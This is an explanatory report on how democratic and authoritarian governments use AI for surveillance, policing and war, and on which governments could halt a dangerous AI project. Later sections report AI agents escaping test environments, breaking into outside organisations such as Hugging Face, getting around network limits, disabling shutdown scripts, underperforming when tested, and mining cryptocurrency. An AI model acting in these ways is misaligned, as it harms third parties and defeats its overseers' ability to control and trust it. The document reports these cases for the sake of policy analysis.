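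A company has less freedom in these choices as it grows. Anthropic now has public shareholders in New York, and UA.News reported that some of its computing contracts last 20 years. It now has the most freedom in choosing where to locate computing capacity it hasn't yet ordered.

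## How democratic and authoritarian states use AI on people

Governments rarely need a frontier model to watch or punish people. Police forces use cameras that recognise faces or licence plates, welfare offices score applications for signs of fraud, and armies use software to help choose targets. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six systems of this kind to find out which features make repression easier. They found these features under both democratic and authoritarian governments, in varying combinations, although they had expected significant differences between the two.

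### Six systems in six countries

Sania and colleagues used four criteria to select systems. Each system needed credible evidence that it used AI and enough public documentation in English. It also had to be used for surveillance, information control or predictive policing, which means estimating in advance who might be a threat or break the law. Together, the systems had to come from a range of political regimes.

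| System | Where | V-Dem class in the study | What it does | Current state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Liberal democracy | Reads licence plates for police, businesses and neighbourhoods | Expanding |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Electoral democracy | Compare passing faces with a police watchlist | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Liberal democracy | Looked for possible fraud in welfare applications | Abandoned |
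| Lavender | Israel, used on Gaza | Electoral democracy | Recommended people as military targets | Reportedly no longer in use |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) | Xinjiang, China | Closed autocracy | Combines personal data to flag people to the police | Expanding |
| Sfera | Moscow | Electoral autocracy | Recognises faces in the metro | Expanding |

V-Dem has since moved the United States to the electoral democracies.

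Sania and colleagues examined each system at ten stages, from the original idea through purchase, design and testing to launch and oversight. They used audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots, official statements and journalism, and did most of this work in July and August 2025. They then looked for features that supported six practices typical of authoritarian rule.

| Practice | Systems in democracies | Systems in China and Russia |
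|---|---|---|
| Expanding the power to use force or threats | Flock, British vans, Lavender | IJOP, Sfera |
| Weakening oversight | Flock, British vans, Lavender | Sfera |
| Keeping safeguards that exist mostly on paper | Flock, Lavender | None |
| Controlling information, including by invasive monitoring | None | IJOP, Sfera |
| Acting against people before they have done anything | None | IJOP, Sfera |
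| Singling out minorities or other groups | SlimmeCheck, Lavender | IJOP |

The most common feature, found in four of the six systems, was a connection to many other databases. Moscow introduced Sfera as a way for people to pay for the metro with their faces, but by 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. The police also arrested some former protesters shortly before public holidays. In the United States, Flock's customers include shops and homeowners' associations whose staff get no legal training. Police officers must record why they search Flock's data, but investigators found that the reasons were often too vague to audit.

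Sania and colleagues reasonably concluded that regime type doesn't fully account for these features, but their results suggest that it accounts for some. They found invasive information control and preemptive action against people only in China and Russia. They also found no safeguards there, even on paper, but this may reflect missing evidence, since they found less information about oversight of IJOP, Sfera and Lavender than of the other systems.

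The study's six cases show that a democracy can build or buy a system with features that help repression, but not how often this happens or whether it is as common in democracies as elsewhere, because the researchers picked systems that already caused concern. They also recorded only the features that enable repression and left those that limit it for later research. Courts, journalists and elected councils mostly limit repression, so the study largely leaves out the main way a democracy could differ.

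In Xinjiang, cameras and sensors collect huge amounts of data, but simple rules rather than machine learning seem to determine whom the police detain. A government can therefore repress people on a large scale without help from a company like OpenAI or DeepSeek.

### Xinjiang and its closest Western counterparts

Most of China's Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim minority, live in the north-western region of Xinjiang. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which combines Uyghurs' biometric, medical, location, electricity and phone data. Officials can add reports that someone preached without permission or donated to a mosque. Some of the cameras connected to the platform run software designed to detect Uyghur faces.

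According to a leaked police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, IJOP flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, almost two-thirds, to "education and training" centres and detained another 706.

Several Western systems were similar in design. Chicago's police scored people on their risk of being involved in a shooting, as attacker or victim. The Dutch government's SyRI system combined tax, housing, benefits and other records to look for fraud, mostly in poor neighbourhoods.

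| System | Scale | Legal basis | Who could challenge it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJOP, Xinjiang | 24,412 people flagged in one week | Broad rules on terrorism and extremism | Nobody independent of the Communist Party | No known success |
| Chicago's risk scores | Nearly 400,000 people | General police powers | Courts, the city council, an inspector general | Police dropped it in 2019 |
| Flock, United States | More than 6,000 cities | Local contracts and differing state laws | Residents, through courts and councils | Some cities ended their contracts |
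| Facial recognition vans, Britain | 13 police forces | General police powers and a patchwork of guidance | People whose faces the police scan | One force lost in court in 2020, but use has grown |
| SyRI, Netherlands | Projects in a few cities | A national law | Citizens and campaign groups | A court struck the law down in 2020 |
| SlimmeCheck, Amsterdam | A pilot in one city | Welfare law | Applicants, the council, outside auditors | The city abandoned it |

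The Dutch cases are the clearest successes. A court in The Hague ruled that the SyRI law violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The city ended SlimmeCheck without a court ruling. Before the pilot, its developers found that the system wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship more often than others, and they tried to correct the bias. The pilot then performed worse than the existing process, and the city cited that result when it ended the project. Sania and colleagues argue that clear tests before a launch make it easier for officials to abandon a system.

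The British case is less encouraging. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The force rewrote its policies and kept using the technology, which other forces have since adopted. Parliament had still not passed a law specifically on facial recognition when Sania and colleagues did their research.

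In the United States, Austin and Evanston were among the cities that stopped using Flock's licence plate cameras in 2025. Other customers can keep theirs, and the company can't reliably detect misuse by the people who search the data. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant for a week or more of a person's past phone locations, but it hasn't decided whether this applies to a large network of licence plate cameras. Sania and colleagues consider such fragmented systems an underrated danger because so many parties share responsibility that none can easily be held to account.

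People in democracies can successfully challenge how the state uses AI on them, which is a large difference from Xinjiang, but such challenges work slowly. Chicago police scored people for about six years before they stopped. In Xinjiang, the Chinese government said in December 2019 that everyone in the centres had "graduated". No court had ordered their release, and the same leadership could reverse the decision.

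### Facial recognition and protest in China

Detention figures don't show how much a government gains from AI, since it could also arrest people without AI. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tried to measure this gain in China. They collected records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news outlets reported between 2014 and 2020, and of almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. In 28,023 of these contracts, police and other security agencies bought from companies that make facial recognition software.

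The economists first compared each prefecture, a Chinese administrative area, with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varies), security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more AI in the next quarter. Something else might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the economists repeated the analysis using only the unrest they could predict from local weather and from unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

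Beraja and colleagues found that weather favouring unrest came with a smaller rise in unrest where police had more AI. They used weather because police buy more AI where they expect trouble, so comparing unrest in places with and without it would be misleading. With an average stock of police AI, one standard deviation more of such weather came with 0.92 standard deviations more unrest. With a stock one standard deviation above average, the rise was 0.69, a quarter lower. The reduction was at least half where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras.

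Two further checks support the result. Cameras alone had no clear effect, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other civilian bodies. But the estimate for AI alone is imprecise, with a 95% range from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Censorship could also affect the protest count, though the pattern was similar for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest.

Beraja and colleagues also found that a company produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 49%, in the two years after its first security contract in an area with recent unrest. Many of these products were for commercial customers, and the company became about three times as likely to start exporting. This is good evidence that a home government can influence what its AI companies build by being a large customer. Chinese frontier developers may not benefit in the same way, because language models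 are trained on very different data from face recognition systems.

The study covers only China, so it can't show whether a democratic police force would get the same results from the same tools. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) dispute the common assumption that AI benefits autocracies more because they can use it without oversight. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI. Some forecasts that AI could make authoritarian rule permanent go much further than this evidence.

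### War and targeting

Domestic rights protect people least when a government uses AI on foreigners, above all in war. The best-documented case involves a democracy, Israel. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers, that the army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said the army accepted an error rate of about 10%, which would mean up to 3,700 people were wrongly marked.

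Lavender's indicators included frequent changes of phone or address, which are common among people fleeing a war. According to the investigation, analysts often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database. It said its analysts check whether each target meets the requirements of international law and army directives. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because the army hasn't published its records.

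The United States has a more detailed public policy. In a 2023 directive, the Pentagon required autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and ordered senior officials to review most new ones. It did not require a person to approve each attack. In 2026, the Pentagon insisted on being able to use AI for any lawful purpose, which led to its dispute with Anthropic. That position left targeting decisions to the military and existing law.

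China is the only one of the three to have called for a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, at UN talks in 2018. But in a 2022 paper it defined the unacceptable kind very narrowly. One condition was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started, and few armies would want such a weapon anyway. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is no record of its targeting to compare with Israel's or America's.

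Democratic and authoritarian states sometimes take the same position on military AI. At a summit on the subject in Spain in February 2026, 35 countries endorsed a set of principles, but neither the United States nor China did. The two countries had agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Courts in democracies give foreign targets a little protection, whereas a Chinese court could not hear a challenge to a military strike. In 2006 Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the army must have strong evidence before it kills a suspected militant, and that an independent investigation must follow. American judges have been less willing to get involved. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit dismissed a case over the bombing of a factory in Sudan because it considered the decision to bomb it a political question.

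### Immigrants and critics abroad

Immigrants have more rights than people in a foreign war zone, but usually can't vote. In April 2025 the US immigration enforcement agency, ICE, gave the American company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system that helps officials choose whom to deport and track who leaves. People facing deportation can usually appear before an immigration judge, but those judges work for the Justice Department, not an independent court.

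Federal agencies can also obtain data from local surveillance. The news site CalMatters reported in 2025 that police in California were sharing licence plate data with ICE and the Border Patrol in violation of state law. Sania and colleagues found that informal arrangements of this kind let federal agencies get around state limits on the data.

Authoritarian governments watch critics who have moved abroad. These critics may have legal rights against the police in their new country, but they can't use them against officials in the country they left. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned accounts whose users had debugged code for a social media monitoring tool and analysed screenshots of announcements for Uyghur rights protests. The users' promotional material said the tool could send information about protests overseas to Chinese embassies and intelligence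 agents.

### When the developer and the user are in different countries

OpenAI did not build the monitoring tool, but its model helped someone else build it. On a much larger scale, countries buy surveillance technology that was developed elsewhere. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,636 such deals between 2008 and 2021 and compared the buyers. The table gives the average number of deals per buying country among the 100 largest economies.

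| Seller | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |

Mature democracies bought more than twice as much in total, partly because they are richer. To account for this, the economists compared trade in surveillance AI with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robotics. On that measure, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a weak democracy or autocracy than to a mature democracy. The United States showed no such preference.

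One possible reason is that American companies refuse some customers. Of the 23 American companies in the data, IBM, Microsoft and Google had policies against certain sales, but the pattern existed before the first of these policies in 2018. Chinese software may also suit such governments better because Chinese police helped shape it.

Some governments may buy surveillance AI to control unrest. The economists found that weak democracies and autocracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy it from China in a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher. They found no such increase in mature democracies, or in purchases from the United States.

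Election quality also declined in countries that bought more Chinese AI during unrest. Beraja and colleagues think the same governments may have bought surveillance tools and weakened elections for the same reason, and they don't claim that the technology caused the decline. Purchases of American AI during unrest came with a decline of similar size, though that estimate is less certain. This suggests that the buyer's intentions matter more than which country the seller is from.

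Only 1 of the 21 weak democracies and autocracies that bought the most Chinese AI during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 that bought less. With so few countries, a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025) examines what happened after the Chinese company Huawei supplied digital technology to governments. Because the study covers one supplier, it largely holds the developer constant and allows a closer test of whether the recipient's political system matters. It estimates what would have happened in each recipient country without Huawei by combining data from similar countries. The study found that Huawei's technology increased digital repression in autocracies but had no effect in democracies. The paper suggests that privacy laws, institutions that punish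 abuses, and active civil societies explain the difference. Much of this technology was ordinary telecommunications equipment, so the result may not apply fully to AI.

Researchers disagree about which countries buy China's technology. Stanford CDDRL's *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism* reports that autocracies were no more likely than other countries to receive Huawei's technology. This seems to conflict with the pattern in surveillance AI, but the two findings cover different products, and many of Huawei's contracts are secret. In Africa, autocracies received 81% of Huawei's transfers, according to an earlier version of *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*. A University of Chicago student thesis, *Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), argues that existing research substantially overstates China's export of digital repression.

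The result for democracies also depends on which countries count as democracies. Stanford CDDRL treats India as a democracy that represses people digitally and describes it as a world leader in shutting down the internet, but V-Dem classifies India as an electoral autocracy. If researchers excluded every repressive government from the democratic group, that definition alone could produce the finding that democracies don't repress people.

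Technology from democracies also reaches authoritarian police. Reuters reported in 2023 that Moscow's facial recognition system relied partly on chips from the American companies Nvidia and Intel. South Wales Police bought its system from the Japanese company NEC. In both cases, the government using the technology decided whom to look for and what to do after finding them.

A developer has more influence over how states use its AI when it runs the system itself. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to Unit 8200, the Israeli intelligence unit that developed Lavender, after The Guardian reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store Palestinians' phone calls. OpenAI could ban the accounts linked to the Chinese monitoring tool because it ran the models those accounts used. But its investigators believed that the tool itself ran on a version of Llama, and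 Meta could not cut off access in the same way because it had published Llama's weights.

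## Which governments are better placed to stop a dangerous AI project

If a developer is about to lose control of an AI system, its government's values matter less than they do for surveillance or war. They also matter less than whether the government learns of the danger and acts in time.

A government can be good at learning about dangerous AI projects but bad at acting on what it learns, or the reverse. For example, a hypothetical government with an 80% chance of learning about a dangerous project and a 30% chance of acting on what it learns would stop 24% of such projects, as would one with those percentages swapped. People who trust democracies usually argue that problems come to light there, while people who trust China on this point argue that its rulers would act.

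### The case that democracies correct their mistakes

Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state who directs the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, said in Stanford Engineering's *The future of emerging technologies* that she expected AI development to involve mistakes and wanted them to happen in a democracy, where Congress holds hearings and journalists investigate. She said China would do what it did with COVID-19: "They'll hide it, they'll lie about it." According to Cookson (2024), she had made the same comparison in a 2024 speech, saying that authoritarian governments "hide the facts" and won't answer questions.

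This argument holds only if someone outside the company discovers that something is wrong, or hears it from an employee, and can say so in public. The publicity must then lead the company or the government to change course, whether through hearings, lawsuits or the next election. The change also has to come before the harm is permanent.

Democracies often don't meet the last condition. After the second fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, on March 10, 2019, China's aviation regulator grounded the aircraft within about a day, while the American regulator waited until March 13. Grounding an American aircraft also cost China less than it cost the United States. Journalists and congressional investigators later exposed much of what had gone wrong at Boeing and its regulator, but only after the two crashes had killed 346 people. The world could learn from those crashes because the damage was limited.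 A hearing would be useless after an AI system had permanently escaped everyone's control. Rice's argument therefore applies much better to early, smaller failures that could warn people about a larger one.

Rice also cited this ability to expose mistakes as one reason for favouring light regulation, but that conclusion doesn't easily follow. Journalists and congressional committees need documents, test results and witnesses, and a company with no duty to report incidents or protect employees who speak up can withhold most of these. The argument therefore supports at least requiring companies to report incidents and protect those employees, even for someone who opposes stricter rules.

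### The case that the Communist Party would stop a rogue AI

Victor Shih, an expert on China's leadership at the University of California, San Diego, thought the Chinese Communist Party was afraid that someone, perhaps even one of its own members, would use AI to take power from it. The Party therefore wanted "a way of stopping everything if it comes to it", he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Xi Jinping's paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*. Shih pointed to a Davos speech by Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who oversees science and technology. By Shih's account, Ding said that China should invest in AI but shouldn't go all out without knowing what the brakes are.

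Other people have since extended Shih's remarks to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. They argue that an AI nobody could control would threaten the Party's rule as surely as a human rival would, so even a government that cares mainly about keeping power has a strong motive to stop it. This argument fits what is known about the state's power over companies, since Chinese officials can halt a public service or a share sale with little fear of the courts.

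Shih had less evidence about how officials would stop an AI system. He expected them to designate people in government agencies and companies who could do so. He was "all but certain" that DeepSeek already had such a person or team, but he inferred this from the teams that monitor content at China's large internet companies. When Patel asked what would make them act, Shih gave the example of a model producing material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than the censors could remove it.

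A team with that job would read what a model publishes, so it might easily miss a model that gave politically harmless answers while hiding its abilities from testers or copying itself to another computer. The Party could also fear the wrong danger from AI, because its officials have decades of experience with subversive speech but none with a machine that deceives its developers.

Shih gave other reasons for doubt in the same interview. He said Chinese policy repeatedly goes wrong because the Party protects its power even when it could survive a better policy, for instance by refusing to let scientists become more independent. Independent scientists are among the people most likely to notice a dangerous model. Shih thought expert advice reaches the top through many channels, but President Xi Jinping now leads many of the decision-making groups, and Shih said nobody in them would dare disagree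 with him. China could probably stop a project very quickly if Xi recognised the danger, but few people could change his mind if he thought the project was essential to beating the United States, which Shih described as one of his most important goals.

### What China's safety rules cover

Chinese officials have been writing about the possibility of losing control of AI since 2024. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes a framework issued in September 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. According to the framework, it could not be ruled out that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A second version in 2025 added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control".

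The third version of the AI safety framework from TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, appeared in September 2026 at the opening of the country's annual cybersecurity week, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes further than earlier versions, warning that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and that people may fail to predict or control where this leads. It describes models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, others that deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, and others that broke out of test environments into real systems. The committee calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control.

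The committee attributes these examples to industry reports and doesn't name the models or their developers. The break-ins closely resemble incidents that American companies had disclosed that summer. Chinese officials may therefore have learned about the danger partly from American disclosures, which somewhat supports Rice's view of what openness can achieve.

But the framework consists of recommendations, and the committee still puts promoting AI innovation first. China's binding rules mostly deal with other risks. For example, public AI services must pass a security assessment before release. TC260's 2024 requirements for the assessment call for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and list 31 risks to check, including violations of "core socialist values", discrimination and copyright infringement, but not loss of control. The assessment also doesn't cover models used only for internal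 research.

Policy on AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision, is more directly relevant. According to a Reuters report in The Standard (2026), three Chinese agencies issued such a policy in May. The agencies listed "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour. China has also begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said would be the first in the world.

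China may follow with a wider set of standards. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a news summary that cites Bloomberg, reported in November that the standards would cover AI systems from development to use, but found no timetable. Enforcement has other priorities for now, and China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributed the stricter enforcement of 2026 to rules on labelling AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors.

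### How fast the Chinese state can act

An example from 2026 supports the claim that Chinese officials can change companies' behaviour quickly. Rules on AI services that imitate a human companion took effect on July 15, and the South China Morning Post reported beforehand that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom agents of this kind. The companies gave up a popular type of product without publicly fighting the rules. However, the rules mainly concern harms to users, such as emotional dependence.

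A government that can immediately demand data on AI exports has an advantage in an emergency. On October 16, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reported that the controls would cover the weights and source code of some of the most capable models. The public had a month to comment on the draft, but companies had to start registering exports at once, including those already under way. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the export list and suggested that officials wanted better data before deciding what to license.

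A ministry spokesperson said the draft controls would help keep AI "under human control". They would restrict who outside China can obtain a model, but a company could still train a dangerous one in China. The draft also exempts open-source technology that is already public.

China's refusal of Nvidia's H200 chips shows that its government will slow its own AI developers for a national goal. Chinese authorities held back imports after the US government allowed the sales, even though Chinese developers were short of computing power. In August 2026, Nvidia still assumed no data-centre revenue from China in its sales forecast, according to HotHardware. The goal seems to have been a domestic chip industry, which would help China compete for longer. People who think China is more cautious than the United States often mention this case, but it isn't evidence that officials would accept a similar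 delay for safety.

### When the news embarrasses officials

Rice's main evidence is the early weeks of COVID-19, which support both sides to some extent. On December 30, 2019, Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about a new illness, and four days later the police reprimanded him for spreading rumours. Internal documents obtained by the Associated Press showed that national health officials privately discussed the threat of a serious epidemic on January 14. The government didn't publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until January 20. Three days later, it closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people.

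China lost weeks at the start of the COVID-19 outbreak because officials withheld bad news or punished people for sharing it, but it then acted faster than most democracies could have. An AI developer's local government might also suppress bad news, as Wuhan's did, because a leading company brings it jobs and prestige. The national government might then not learn of a dangerous project in time to stop it.

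Openness didn't guarantee a quick response in the United States either. On February 7, 2020, President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that the coronavirus was deadlier than flu, but he played down the danger in public. Woodward recorded the conversation but didn't publish it until September, in a book.

Another Chinese case is closer to a dangerous research project. In November 2018, MIT Technology Review revealed that He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, was trying to create gene-edited babies. The Chinese government ordered him to stop within days, and a court later sent him to prison for three years. But officials found out, or at least acted, only after a foreign magazine had published the story, and the first two babies had already been born.

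### Who acted first in 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 are a more direct test, because AI systems from several developers got around the limits on them. The table also includes two cases where a government acted before any known incident.

| Event | Who disclosed it or acted first | Who limited the work or product |
|---|---|---|
| Security concerns about Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | US government | US government, until it lifted its order |
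| Human-like AI services in China, July | Chinese government | ByteDance and Alibaba, because of new rules |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, July | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| Anthropic models broke into outside organisations, from April | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a British test environment, August | Outside researchers | Nobody, as far as the public knows |
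| An OpenAI agent got around network limits during training, September | OpenAI | OpenAI |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI made this connection about a week after the attack ended, and a government inspector who relied on what OpenAI knew would have learned of it no sooner.

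Anthropic said on July 30 that its models had broken into three organisations during faulty tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the earliest incident was in April, about three months before the public heard about it. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. These delays suggest that Rice's first condition, that somebody finds out, was met in the United States, but slowly.

The companies then limited their own work. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run of one type of training on hold until August 28. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training for several weeks. After the September incident, OpenAI announced a wider pause on training and using its most capable models with tools. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably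 stayed within the limits it was given in tests. By December, outside testers were evaluating GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI had evidently resumed at least some of this work.

No regulator is known to have ordered any of these pauses. The pauses show that American developers can stop temporarily when their own systems frighten or embarrass them, but each company decided what to stop and when to start again. A developer that cared less about its reputation, or had less money, might have kept going or restarted sooner.

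### Employees, evaluators and investigators

Some of the clearest warnings came from employees. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) describes two Anthropic researchers who spoke publicly in September. Jacob Coxon, who had just left the company, said people who build advanced AI seriously believe it could kill humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance of this within ten years at more than 10%.

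On September 12, days after Coxon's warning, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating how fast the industry moves, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to accept evaluators too. Amodei may have planned the essay earlier, so the timing doesn't prove that the employees changed his mind. But they could speak openly about the danger without going to prison, while a researcher at a Chinese developer would probably have to warn officials privately and hope that the right ones listened.

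Outside evaluators did more after the incidents than before them. Redwood Research and METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, published reports in late August on the Hugging Face attack. According to The Next Web, Britain's AI Security Institute found that an early version of GPT-6 Astra sometimes carried out attacks in a simulation that nobody had asked for. The institute published this on September 28, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model with added safeguards. The institute can inform the public and the developer, but it has no power to stop an American or Chinese company.

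American investigators provided the scrutiny that Rice described, but they moved more slowly than the companies. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating several AI developers. Axios reported that the FTC investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the incident can't have been the original reason for it. On October 5, nearly three months after the attack, the New York City Council heard from AI companies and recently departed employees, but it can't halt OpenAI's training in California.

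President Trump, who has the most power to intervene, said he didn't want to. By mid-September he had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios. Later that month he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. The White House Accord that followed was voluntary and gave nobody the power to stop a project. Voters elected a new Congress in November, but it won't meet until January, about six months after the Hugging Face attack.

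### Power to stop a company and willingness to use it

In June, a US government order led Anthropic to shut down two frontier models worldwide, so weak laws alone can't explain why the government didn't act after the later incidents. The order was about foreigners' access to powerful systems. Officials seem to have been much more willing to keep American AI away from others than to slow it down at home.

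American courts could also delay the government in stopping a project. A reckless developer that wanted to keep training could use the same protections that let Anthropic resist the Pentagon. A judge would probably give the government more leeway in an emergency, but officials would still need evidence that the danger was real, and the developer would hold most of that evidence. A Chinese company could hardly delay its government in this way.

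Rivalry makes both the American and Chinese governments less willing to stop a dangerous project. A president who thinks China is close behind will see any pause at home as helping China catch up. Chinese leaders have a similar reason to let their developers continue, and perhaps a stronger one, since those developers are behind. Shih's argument depends on the Party fearing an uncontrollable AI more than American dominance, and so far no public case has forced the Party to choose between them.

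The rivalry can also stop a government from taking a warning seriously. When Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk called for slower development, the state-run China Daily described their calls as a "coordinated play" to keep the United States dominant, and Global Times, also state-run, compared them to the Cold War, CNA reported. China's foreign ministry spokesman was more measured, saying on September 15 that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards against AI "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat. But if officials in Beijing believe that American warnings are a trick, they may discount good evidence because it comes from an American company. American officials could make the same mistake about a Chinese warning.

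A government's willingness to stop a project can change faster than its institutions. A serious accident at home might persuade Trump or Xi to stop a project the next day. The Chinese government would probably find it easier to enforce such a decision on all its developers, while Americans would be more likely to find out whether their government had stopped the right project.

### What outsiders don't know about China

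Kimi K3's escape from a British test environment is one of at least two public incidents of this kind with Chinese models. In December 2025, a team linked to Alibaba reported in a technical paper that its agent ROME had opened a connection to an outside computer during training and diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency. So Chinese companies don't always keep such failures secret. Still, much less is publicly known about incidents at Chinese developers than at American ones. Chinese models were months behind the American ones for most of the year, so they may have caused fewer incidents. Chinese developers also seem to test less for dangerous behaviour, so they may have missed some. Or they may have noticed other incidents and told only the government, or nobody.

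Reporting incidents privately to the government could still help safety. Under Chinese rules in force since November 2025, companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to officials, in many cases within four hours. If a Chinese company's model broke into another company's network, the regulator might know long before an American regulator would learn of a similar incident in the US. On September 1, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, called for vigilance about frontier models that get around test environments and attack real systems, The Standard reported. She could have been referring to the American incidents, to Kimi K3 or to an undisclosed incident in China.

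Open weights make up for a little of this secrecy, because researchers anywhere can download a model and test it. But they can't see what an unreleased model did on the developer's computers, or whether an engineer's warning reached anyone who could act on it. Outsiders also can't check Shih's guess about the people at DeepSeek who could shut a project down.

American disclosure has gaps as well. Much of what is known about the 2026 incidents comes from voluntary disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, and xAI or Meta might have had similar incidents without disclosing them. But American incidents can also become public through reporters, former employees, victims and state regulators, and most of these routes are weaker or missing in China. Fewer known incidents in China would therefore not show that Chinese projects are safer.

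In September, the US and Chinese governments announced a channel for discussing AI incidents. If China used it to report an accident nobody else had discovered, that would be the first strong evidence that its government notices such accidents and is willing to admit them.

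## The case for a democratic lead in AI and the case against it

Many people in American AI companies and in Washington think it matters a great deal whether the United States or China has the most capable AI, even though neither government has shown that it would stop its own developers from losing control of a system. They want democracies to stay ahead. Their argument has five premises:

1. Advanced AI will give whoever holds it lasting power.
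2. The holder will be able to control it.
3. A democracy would use that power better than an authoritarian state would.
4. Democracies can keep the lead they have now.
5. Keeping it won't add too much to other risks, such as loss of control or war.

Critics have attacked all five. Someone can be certain that the Chinese government would misuse advanced AI and still reject the argument, for example because they think racing to prevent this is more dangerous.

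### Who makes the argument

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out an influential version of the case for a democratic lead in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed an "entente" of democracies that would develop AI quickly and keep advanced chips away from their rivals. As Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the plan, authoritarian countries could then become liberal democracies and share the economic benefits, or face a superior military equipped with AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI had made a similar case in the Washington Post in July 2024, writing that the world could have either AI led by the United States and its allies or an authoritarian kind, with "no third option".

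The most detailed recent case for a democratic lead is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which the company published in May while it was suing the US government. Anthropic expects AI systems comparable to a "country of geniuses in a data center" by 2028 and describes two scenarios for that year. In one, the US government has closed the gaps in its chip controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, the gaps remain, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains an advantage by using AI more widely in its economy and armed forces. Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competitors, so its claims need checking, but it has made them consistently for years.

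Some longtermists, who give great weight to people who might live in the far future, are more concerned with moral progress than with present-day repression. They accept that the Chinese Communist Party might give most people comfortable lives if it controlled the future, and might even become less repressive once nobody could overthrow it. But they think open societies have been better at changing their minds about who deserves moral concern, and that in a very large future civilisation, better values could matter more than anything happening now. This argument depends on guessing how an unprecedented regime would behave over centuries.

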